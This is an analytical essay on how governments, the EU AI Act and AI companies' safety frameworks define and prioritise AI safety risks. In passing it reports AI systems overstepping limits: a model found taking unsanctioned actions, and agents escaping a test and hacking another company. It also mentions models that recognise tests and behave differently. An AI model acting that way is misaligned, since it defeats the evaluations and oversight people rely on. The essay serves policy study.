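In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide to the meeting, officials noted that AI safety has no universally agreed definition. They suggested a broad one: preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological or economic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini later recommended much the same definition. But the officials then confined the summit mainly to frontier AI and to two kinds of risk:

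- Misuse, in which somebody deliberately does harm with the help of an AI system, for example in a biological attack or a cyberattack.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced system.

The officials left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to others, but denied minimising these risks. They said the summit should not duplicate the work on wider risks already under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and other bodies, and in the UK's own plans for regulation.

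Diplomacy also affected the agenda. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank, then at the Washington think tank, counts nine participating countries that belonged to none of the main existing forums on AI, including China, Indonesia and Nigeria. He also notes that the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to cover only non-state attackers. US officials worried a good deal about Chinese hacking, but arguing about it would have undermined the effort to include China. The summit therefore treated misuse as something criminals and terrorists do, and largely left out misuse by states.

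### A broad declaration with a narrow plan

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Its wording is much broader than the guide's. The signatories observed that people already use AI in housing, employment, health and justice. They called for action on human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, all of which they described as "critically important". They discussed misuse and control of frontier AI only after these issues.

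The signatories' promises were narrower than their list of concerns. On everyday harms, they mostly welcomed work already under way elsewhere. On frontier AI, they set themselves the agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies, including ways to evaluate and test models. If we infer the problem from these commitments, as Bacchi recommends, it is that governments did not know enough about what the newest models could do.

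Participants discussed other remedies, each of which implies a different view of the AI safety problem. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists these remedies as ideas for later summits.

| Idea that participants postponed | Problem it implies |
|---|---|
| Turn companies' voluntary commitments into law | Companies may not keep their promises |
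| Presume that a model is dangerous until someone proves it safe | The public bears the risk while the evidence is incomplete |
| Test models early in training | Waiting until a model is finished may be too late |
| Require an infallible off-switch wherever AI runs critical infrastructure | The danger depends on where people use a model |

Several governments and companies immediately agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release. This was the easiest proposal to accept because it required no new law and no promise from companies to withhold a model that did badly.

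### What the critics objected to

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, sent an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), they complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while a few corporations tried to shape the rules. Many campaigners who had come to London met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley.

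Others objected to the choice of harms. Damini Satija, quoted in Amnesty International's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact*, pointed out that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to catch benefit fraudsters, despite research showing that such systems discriminate. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked an audience in London whether it is not existential for an elderly man when he loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

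The organisers' explanation is a reasonable answer to Harris and Satija if the other forums made comparable efforts. In the UK, those efforts had much less money. In October 2023 the government offered companies up to £400,000 to develop ways of reducing bias in AI, but it had already committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The explanation also doesn't address the complaint about the guest list, since a meeting about frontier AI could still have included more of the people it would affect.

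Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues made a more basic criticism, arguing that the summit and similar initiatives focused on unforeseen capabilities and pre-release testing instead of asking who controls frontier AI, who decides when to deploy it and who benefits. They also found the results far too modest for what politicians had called a turning point in history. This second point should trouble people who accept the government's account of the danger as well as those who reject it, because voluntary testing is a weak safeguard against a model that might cause a catastrophe.

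### Why testing suited the problem

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and testing models became its main activity. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023, before it announced the summit, which suggests that the same concern produced both the institute and the summit's agenda.

Testing is a natural response if the danger lies in what a model can do. If officials fear that a chatbot could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, they can ask biologists to write questions that a novice would need answered, put them to the model, and compare its answers with what the novice could find online. They can repeat the test on the next model to see whether the danger is growing. None of this requires access to the company's customers. According to CSIS, the delegates were fairly confident that testing and greater public oversight could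 manage the risk of unexpected capabilities.

A test can show that a model has a capability, but it's much harder to show that the capability is absent. The testers may have prompted the model poorly, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Tests can also reveal tendencies, as when AISI found Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned actions, but the absence of a tendency is hard to show for the same reasons.

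The elderly man in Harris's example may lose his healthcare because the insurer's records are wrong, or because staff approve whatever the software recommends and nobody hears appeals. A government laboratory that examined the model before release would not detect these problems. Participants at Bletchley partly recognised this limitation, noting that some risks depend on context and that testing should therefore continue during deployment.

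Some harms also come from the combined effect of many models and users. In *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) worries about what happens to the shared space in which people make knowledge and culture when machines replace human contributors. A newspaper might dismiss its editors because several competent models are available, each of which would pass a safety test. The AI Security Institute can study some effects on people, and it reports that its experiments on how chatbots persuade appeared in *Science*. But these experiments can't show what happens to a country's press over ten years.

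### Whether a sense of crisis changed British policy

In March 2023 the UK government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, without a new law, to encourage innovation. By June it was planning a summit on the dangers of the most advanced models. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) uses theories that emphasise the role of ideas in policy, and finds that the UK changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, in which people presented AI as a threat to humanity. In her view, the ability to set the agenda for digital policy is becoming a distinct form of power.

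The sequence of events supports Cheung's explanation, but the new models and the warnings about them arrived at almost the same time, so timing alone cannot separate the effect of the framing from that of the technology. Comparison with the European Union helps a little, because its officials saw the same models and continued with a law they had already proposed, while adding rules for general-purpose AI. Even if the technology made some response necessary, that response did not have to be a summit on misuse and loss of control.

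Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* instead describes the events of 2023 as one swing in a longer pattern, in which successive British governments have been optimistic about technology and have alternated between reducing its risks and maximising growth. The two accounts are compatible, since a perceived crisis could have caused the swing. But the pattern suggests that the change was shallower than the talk of extinction implied. The UK created a well-funded institute but passed no general law on AI.

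### From "safety" to "security" in the UK

If an institute's name steers its work, changing the name should change the work. One test came on 14 February 2025, when the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Labour had replaced Sunak's Conservatives in government seven months earlier.

The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's promise in the same announcement that its work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that it had focused on security from the start. But at Bletchley the government had promised that the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control, and in February 2024 the institute had published a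 case study on bias. Kyle and Hogarth were right only in the sense that bias had been a small part of its work.

One addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the same small 2023 competition. He also wanted the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He kept loss of control within its remit, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

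Outside observers thought the change was larger than Kyle admitted. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who saw a pivot from safety towards national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) cites the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI.

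The institute's grants are better evidence of its priorities than either side's description. In May 2024, under the old name, the government announced £8.5 million for "systemic AI safety", which is research on protecting society from problems such as deepfakes or AI failures in banks and hospitals. In July 2025, under the new name, the institute and its partners announced £15 million for alignment research. Some of that money came from companies and charities, so the sums do not measure the government's priorities exactly. Still, people who knew only the new name would probably have expected more money for catching criminals and defending networks, and alignment research is closer to what most people in the field had always called AI safety.

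### From "safety" to "standards" in the US

The US announced its own AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's original remit covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In July 2024, 50 groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, asked the Senate to give the institute a basis in law (Federation of American Scientists, 2024).

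In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new remit no longer included individual rights and concentrated on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The administration also asked CAISI to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

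Much of the security work predated the new name. NIST had already drafted guidance on managing misuse, and the Federation of American Scientists praised the draft's firm position on model theft. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological and cyber capabilities.

The more distinctive change was a focus on competition with China. *CAISI Letter* (US Senate, 2026), which Senator Ted Budd's office published, credits CAISI with a leading role in publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and with research on their security vulnerabilities.

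| Area of work | Before the new name | After it |
|---|---|---|
| UK: bias | In the remit, with a little testing | Outside the remit |
| UK: crime | One kind of misuse among several | A dedicated team |
| UK: loss of control | In the remit | In the remit, with a large grant programme on alignment |
| US: individual rights | In the remit | Outside the remit |
| US: biological and cyber risks | Guidance and joint tests | Still a priority |
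| US: Chinese models | Not a prominent task | Public comparisons with American models |

Both governments dropped the subjects closest to AI ethics and kept testing AI models for weapons and cyberattack risks. Elections explain this at least as well as the new names do. In March 2025, three months before the US institute was renamed, *Wired* reported that NIST had told the institute's research partners to remove "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their stated aims. The new administration wanted different work before it chose a name to suit it.

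The differences between the two institutes also match politics more closely than the words they used. Both saw the same models improve at hacking and biology, and both dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute then paid for alignment research, while the American one publicised the weaknesses of Chinese models. The new names may still have made it harder for staff to propose a study of discrimination, but finding out would take internal documents or interviews.

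### "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi

The summits also dropped "safety" from their names after Bletchley. In May 2024, South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where companies promised to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit a year later.

The agendas broadened with the titles. Trust in AI was one of five themes in Paris, alongside others such as the future of work and AI in the public interest. In Delhi, one of seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. The hosts chose both the titles and the agendas, so the titles can't be assumed to have caused the change. The US and UK refused to sign the Paris declaration, which the British government said did not deal adequately with national security. Kyle renamed the institute three days later.

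The Bletchley summit also commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI from 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), the resulting International AI Safety Report covers misuse and loss of control, but also bias, job losses, privacy and environmental damage. The experts therefore used "safety" in nearly the broad sense that officials had set aside for the summit.

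### One Chinese word for both

The distinction Kyle drew is hard to make in Chinese, which uses the word *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security. In an ordinary Chinese translation, the AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute have the same name.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which can make an international agreement easier to reach but less informative. If British and Chinese officials promise to cooperate on the *anquan* of AI, the British may be thinking of models that escape human control, while the Chinese may also be thinking of protecting the state from hackers or preventing chatbots from producing forbidden political speech. A 2024 Chinese technical standard on the *anquan* of generative AI lists both discrimination and violations of "core socialist values" as risks. Calling it either a safety standard or a security standard in English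 will mislead some readers. Britain's AI Safety Institute dropped bias from its work when it became the AI Security Institute, whereas the Chinese term includes bias.

Specialists can separate the two meanings. In Chinese texts on nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses *anquan* for preventing accidents and *anbao* (安保) for preventing theft and sabotage. Negotiators on AI could adopt a similar pair of terms or list the harms they mean.

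### The institutes at the end of 2026

On 29 November 2026 the UK institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were mainly worried about loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

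Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement on AI safety, which he wants the G20 countries to reach while Britain leads the group in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, offer companies independent evaluations and share its expertise with other countries. The latest budget provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services such as schools and hospitals, though the announcement does not give a figure for each.

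Almost two years after the renaming, the institute's most prominent work concerned one of the two risks on the original Bletchley agenda. The most likely reason is technical progress. The directors pointed out that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which brings them closer to systems that improve themselves without human involvement.

Testing still depends on companies' willingness to share their models, because the institute has no legal power to make anyone do so (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. An institute that defines its job as testing the newest models has little to do when it cannot get them, so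 Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it also set requirements for private testing firms and study how to verify what AI agents do.

In the US, describing AI in terms of security may have weakened CAISI. If frontier AI is mainly a matter of national security, a standards agency is not the obvious body to put in charge of it. Budd's letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2026 that the White House was reining in CAISI as concerns about national security grew. By then the administration had issued an executive order on AI "innovation and security", which the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) calls a significant shift in the federal approach.

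Legislators and researchers in both countries have begun to revisit the ideas that the Bletchley participants postponed. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (US Senate, 2026) calls for a law on how the government evaluates frontier models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) would give the institutes formal powers in a crisis and tools such as procedures for shutting down a model. The Senate letter and Onwurah's question treat the problem as a lack of legal authority over companies, while Chatham House also assumes that a dangerous model may get past the tests.

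## The EU AI Act: AI as a product with levels of risk

The European Union already has some of the legal power over AI companies that British and American legislators are now considering. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the first general law on AI. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the first version in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the national governments then added rules for general-purpose models, and they amended the Act in 2026. Because different people wrote these parts at different times, the Act contains more than one account of the problem with AI.

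### Productivity and rights

*What problems is the AI act solving?* (Pham and Davies, 2024) is the fullest WPR study of AI policy. It covers the 2021 proposal and earlier documents from the Commission and its expert group on AI, going back to April 2018. According to Bacchi's summary, Pham and Davies included the earlier documents to understand how the proposal came to make sense.

Pham and Davies had planned to start from the Commission's talk of "trustworthy AI". In the interview *A Conversation on AI Policy, Governance, and the Making of Academic Work* (Pham and Mayer), Pham says that peer reviewers criticised this choice, so she and Davies started from the Act's risk levels instead. This was an improvement, because a risk level determines what a company has to do, whereas almost anybody can endorse trustworthy AI without doing anything.

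Pham and Davies worked back from the risk levels to two problems the Act is meant to address. One is that Europe needs AI in order to be productive. In a 2020 white paper, for example, the Commission promised that AI would make European industry more competitive. The other is that some AI threatens citizens' rights, and in the same white paper the Commission called for defending those rights against high-risk applications.

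Encouraging AI and preventing its harms seem to call for opposite policies, since a government that wants more AI has reason to regulate it lightly. Separating uses by risk makes the two goals compatible, because if only some uses are dangerous, officials can regulate those and encourage the rest. Software that recommends films, for example, doesn't need the same treatment as software that screens job applicants.

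Bacchi connects this with the work of Mitchell Dean, who treats risk as a way of making events calculable so that authorities can govern them. In Dean's view, there is in effect no such thing as risk in reality. The argument here requires only the weaker claim that officials choose where to draw the line between high and low risk, even if the chance that a biased tool will reject a good applicant is real.

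Pham and Davies were especially interested in how these documents portray Europe. The Commission wanted "AI made in Europe" to be known as more ethical and trustworthy than other AI, which would protect European values and serve as a trademark. The Commission still advertises the law this way on its *AI Act* page, writing that it "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". Treating the protection of rights as a selling point makes it easier to overlook cases where that protection costs money.

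They also question whether the policy protects the dignity and rights of "people on the move", such as migrants, and whether it considers AI's effects outside Europe. They add that the documents treat citizens largely as participants in a market.

The final law is more inclusive than this suggests, because it refers to the rights of "natural persons" and not only of citizens. Its gaps are mostly in its exceptions. *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* describes an exception that lets authorities use AI to capture migrants' data without regulation, for instance by identifying people remotely by their face or walk.

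Pham and Davies acknowledge that by studying policy documents they left out industry, the media and campaigners. Their study therefore can't show whether the Commission chose risk levels because of how it saw the problem or because companies lobbied for light regulation. The study also stops in April 2021, before the rules on general-purpose models were added.

### How the law handles a hiring tool

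The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels.

| Level | Example | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | An app that makes fake nude images of real people | Nobody may sell it |
| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider must meet a set of requirements and show that it has done so |
| Transparency risk | A generator of realistic images | The provider must mark the output as artificial |
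| Minimal risk | A spam filter | Nothing specific |

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use appears on a list in one of the Act's annexes. Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads CVs and shows recruiters the five best candidates. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, it will go through these steps:

1. Find the level. Recruitment is on the list, because such systems may affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights at work (Future of Life Institute's *Recital 57*).
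2. Check the exceptions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page exempts systems that, for example, perform only a narrow procedural task. But no exception applies to a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their personal data will usually count as profiling.
3. Meet the requirements. These cover matters such as the quality of the training data, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity.
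4. Assess the result. The company checks its own quality management, documentation and design process. For most listed uses, including hiring, this procedure involves no outside assessor (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*).
5. Declare that the software complies, register it, and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical appliances.

A system's risk level depends on how people use it, so similar software can end up at different levels. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, whose draft was open for comment until July 2026, include many examples.

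| Software | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employment agency's system matches jobseekers with vacancies | Yes | It affects which candidates the agency refers to employers |
| A jobseeker's own app ranks vacancies for her | No | She uses it outside the employer's control |
| A system chooses which social media users see a job advert | Yes | It affects who learns about the job |
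| A system checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register | No | It only confirms a fact |

This procedure suggests that the problem is a particular product that may be dangerous in a particular use, and that a careful manufacturer can make it safe enough to sell. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains that the core of the law follows Europe's existing product safety rules. It resembles the safety-science idea of unacceptable risk, except that it covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

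Rights are harder to fit into this procedure than burns or electric shocks. Suppose the company finds that its software shortlists 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women. The company must then decide whether the difference is a defect, and it has a financial interest in deciding that it isn't. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, criticizes the law more generally for delegating critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or ways for people to seek redress.

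### Models without a particular use

Risk levels are hard to apply to a product with no specific use. The developer of a language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to rank job applicants or to write birthday poems. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that legislators added rules on general-purpose AI because the most powerful models could otherwise fall outside a system based on specific uses.

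The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a law that regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. All developers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as documentation. Developers of the most capable models have additional duties because of "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk that a model's advanced capabilities will cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

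A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security must always assess four risks:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but these four are the ones they cannot skip.

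In the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, the assumed problem is what a model can do, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. This second framing of the problem within the same law is closer to the agenda of the Bletchley summit, or to American laws on catastrophic risk, than to the rules for hiring tools. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes the new rules as a shift from reactive to proactive governance.

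Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* attributes the treatment of systemic risk partly to the influence of AI safety. The main alternative explanation is technical progress, which clearly explains why legislators needed new rules but is less useful for explaining why they chose these ones. They could have left all the duties with whoever adapts a model for a particular use, or included discrimination among the risks that developers must always assess. But models were getting better at biology and hacking while experts drafted the Code, so the choice of risks may reflect evidence as well as outlook.

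The two representations leave a gap. Suppose an employer turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. The chatbot's developer has tested the model for its ability to help with weapons. The employer becomes responsible for testing the hiring tool for bias, even though it did not train the model and may not know what was in the training data.

The Act partly deals with this by requiring the original provider to cooperate. Under the 2026 amendment, this includes sharing documentation and known limitations and giving access for testing (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with much less help.

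### The 2026 amendment

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Legislators presented it as a way to make the Act easier to implement, but its main changes appear to address several different problems.

| Change | Problem it implies |
|---|---|
| Duties for listed uses such as hiring start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products in August 2028 instead of August 2027 | Companies cannot comply at a reasonable cost yet |
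| AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody | The law covers harmless products |
| More companies may process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias | Privacy rules make discrimination hard to detect |
| Nobody may sell or use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Some AI products enable abuse, and their providers do too little to prevent it |

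The delay is based on the view that the regulation, or at least its timing, is the problem. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' reasons, which include late technical standards, late appointment of national authorities and rising costs. The European Parliament briefing supports the point about standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026.

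This is fairly good evidence that treating AI as a product affected what happened next. Product safety law relies heavily on standards to define "safe enough" for manufacturers, so late standards gave legislators a reason to wait. The rules for general-purpose models rely on the Code of Practice instead. They began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on those models.

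But the late standards did not force legislators to delay the law. A company that follows an official standard gets a valuable presumption that it complies, but it can also show compliance in other ways. Legislators could have kept the original date and told companies to do their best. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language around the Omnibus was about simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and only delayed duties that will be just as heavy in December 2027.

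The duties on hiring tools will take effect 16 months later than planned. A tool lawfully on sale before then can stay on sale without meeting them as long as its design does not change significantly. The legislators wrote that the changes would not reduce protection from AI's risks, which is hard to accept for someone who applies for a job in 2027. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant may never find out why the software ranked her low.

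Legislators framed the ban on nudification apps differently, calling nonconsensual intimate images a form of sexual violence, particularly against women, and saying that AI enables such abuse at scale. They did not propose to wait for a technical standard. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The ban covers apps that advertise themselves as "nudifiers". A provider also breaks the law if its image generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such pictures without significant modification, and the provider has not taken adequate precautions, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. A user breaks the law only by using a generator for this purpose. The ban combines the Act's two approaches by naming a harmful use and holding providers responsible for what a general-purpose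 system can do.

The delay and the ban correspond to the two problems that Pham and Davies found in the 2021 proposal. Legislators helped European companies by postponing costly duties, and they protected people's rights by banning an abusive product. The delay is better evidence of their priorities. Banning nudification apps required little sacrifice because few respectable companies depend on them. The duties on high-risk systems set the interests of companies against those of the people their software evaluates, and legislators gave the companies more time.

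Politics and technology also help explain the ban. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member who steered the Omnibus through the European Parliament. Legislators pointed to the spread of these apps since 2024. If they had simply become more worried about rights, we would expect them to have also kept the original date for hiring tools.

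### Harms that no single product causes

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that fixed risk levels fail because many harms come from interactions among AI systems, companies, users and the rules themselves. A system that is harmless alone may do damage as part of a longer chain of decisions.

This could happen in hiring. Suppose a qualified applicant with a two-year gap in her career has a 50% chance of passing the automated screening at each of ten employers. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about 0.1%. But if all ten employers use the same software and it always gives her the same score, the chance is 50%. The software's documentation could report the same pass rate in both cases, and its provider could pass every step of the assessment, because the harm comes from how many employers bought the software.

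Paz also warns that companies will adapt to the categories. They might split a high-risk system into parts, or rebrand it, without making it less harmful. For example, the Commission's draft examples exempt software that only organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. A vendor could sell such a database with a column called "match" that recruiters sort by. This would probably be illegal, but an inspector would have to notice the column to catch it.

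He wants regulators to ask how a rule changes the behaviour of everyone involved, using tools such as simulations, and to revise the rule as they learn. That question is useful to lawmakers but difficult for enforcers, who have to tell a particular company what it did wrong. In the example of the ten employers, each bought a lawful product, and none knew what software the others were using.

A list of uses avoids this difficulty. A company can find out whether the rules apply before it sells a product, and an inspector who finds that a hiring tool lacks documentation can act without first proving that the tool harmed anyone. Courts can treat similar companies alike. In the Omnibus, the legislators made the related argument that timely guidance and standards reduce the risk that countries will apply the rules unevenly.

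The Commission can also add high-risk uses to the list without a new law, as long as they fall in areas the Act already covers, such as employment. For instance, it could require more of hiring software that dominates the market if it had evidence that the same people were being rejected everywhere. Somebody would have to collect that evidence, though, and a provider's assessment of its own product is unlikely to contain it.

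Banning a harmful product doesn't immediately remove it from the market. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. The ban was only one day old, so this is little evidence of how well it will work, but the authorities know which sites to start with.

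## Company safety frameworks and California's catastrophic-risk law

Before any law required it, several AI companies chose which risks to test their models for. They set out these choices in safety frameworks, which describe how dangerous a model may become before the company must add protections or stop developing it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

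### From a risk category to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example. For biological weapons, it works like this:

1. Choose the category. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons qualify, as do cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.
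2. Set thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without human intervention.
3. Test the model. OpenAI uses a version that rarely refuses, because it wants to know what a determined attacker could extract. The tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. If the automated tests are not enough, the company can commission slower studies, such as laboratory experiments.
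4. Add safeguards. A model at High needs protection against theft and misuse before release, for example training to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring of users. At Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

The category also determines which safeguards a model gets. A High rating for cyberattacks requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, while a High rating for AI research requires only protection against theft. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model as useful as a research engineer but poor at hacking could therefore work throughout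 OpenAI without those safeguards.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets alerts below them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the levels for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, but set off an alert for helping with cyberattacks. In response, Google DeepMind tested the model more often and sped up work on its protections.

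On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, its own highest threshold, in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused work and slowed the model down, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at this level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

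These safeguards included new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The threshold may not have been the only reason for OpenAI's caution, since the company was also responding to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a similar jump in Astra's ability to persuade people would not have triggered a pause under the framework, because persuasion no longer had a threshold.

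### How persuasion lost its threshold

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, did track persuasion. Before releasing its o1 model in 2024, the company compared the model's arguments with ones people had posted on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and rated o1 "medium" for persuasion.

The 2025 version dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It would instead address them through measures such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning, investigating influence operations, and supporting laws on labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion had failed. It may well have been the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because propaganda usually works slowly and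 people can sometimes correct the beliefs it creates.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that other teams and society can deal with today's moderate risks. He objects to applying this reasoning to a model that could change opinion across a whole country. He argues that a company needs to track such a capability long before it becomes dangerous, and he worries that OpenAI will put off the problem until it is too late.

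OpenAI's own treatment of biology supports him. At the Critical threshold for biological weapons, the framework calls for better public policy and pandemic preparedness as well as a halt to development. So OpenAI tests for biological risks even though they also require a response from society, but it treats that same requirement as a reason to drop persuasion as a category. It might reply that biological tests are more informative, because experts can check whether a laboratory procedure would work, whereas a change of opinion in a short experiment may not last until an election.

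In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. Law is a better explanation for DeepMind's decision than technical progress, because the two companies had similar technology and the EU's Code of Practice had made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks that July.

The same code led OpenAI to address manipulation again. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But the framework sets no capability levels for manipulation, and OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

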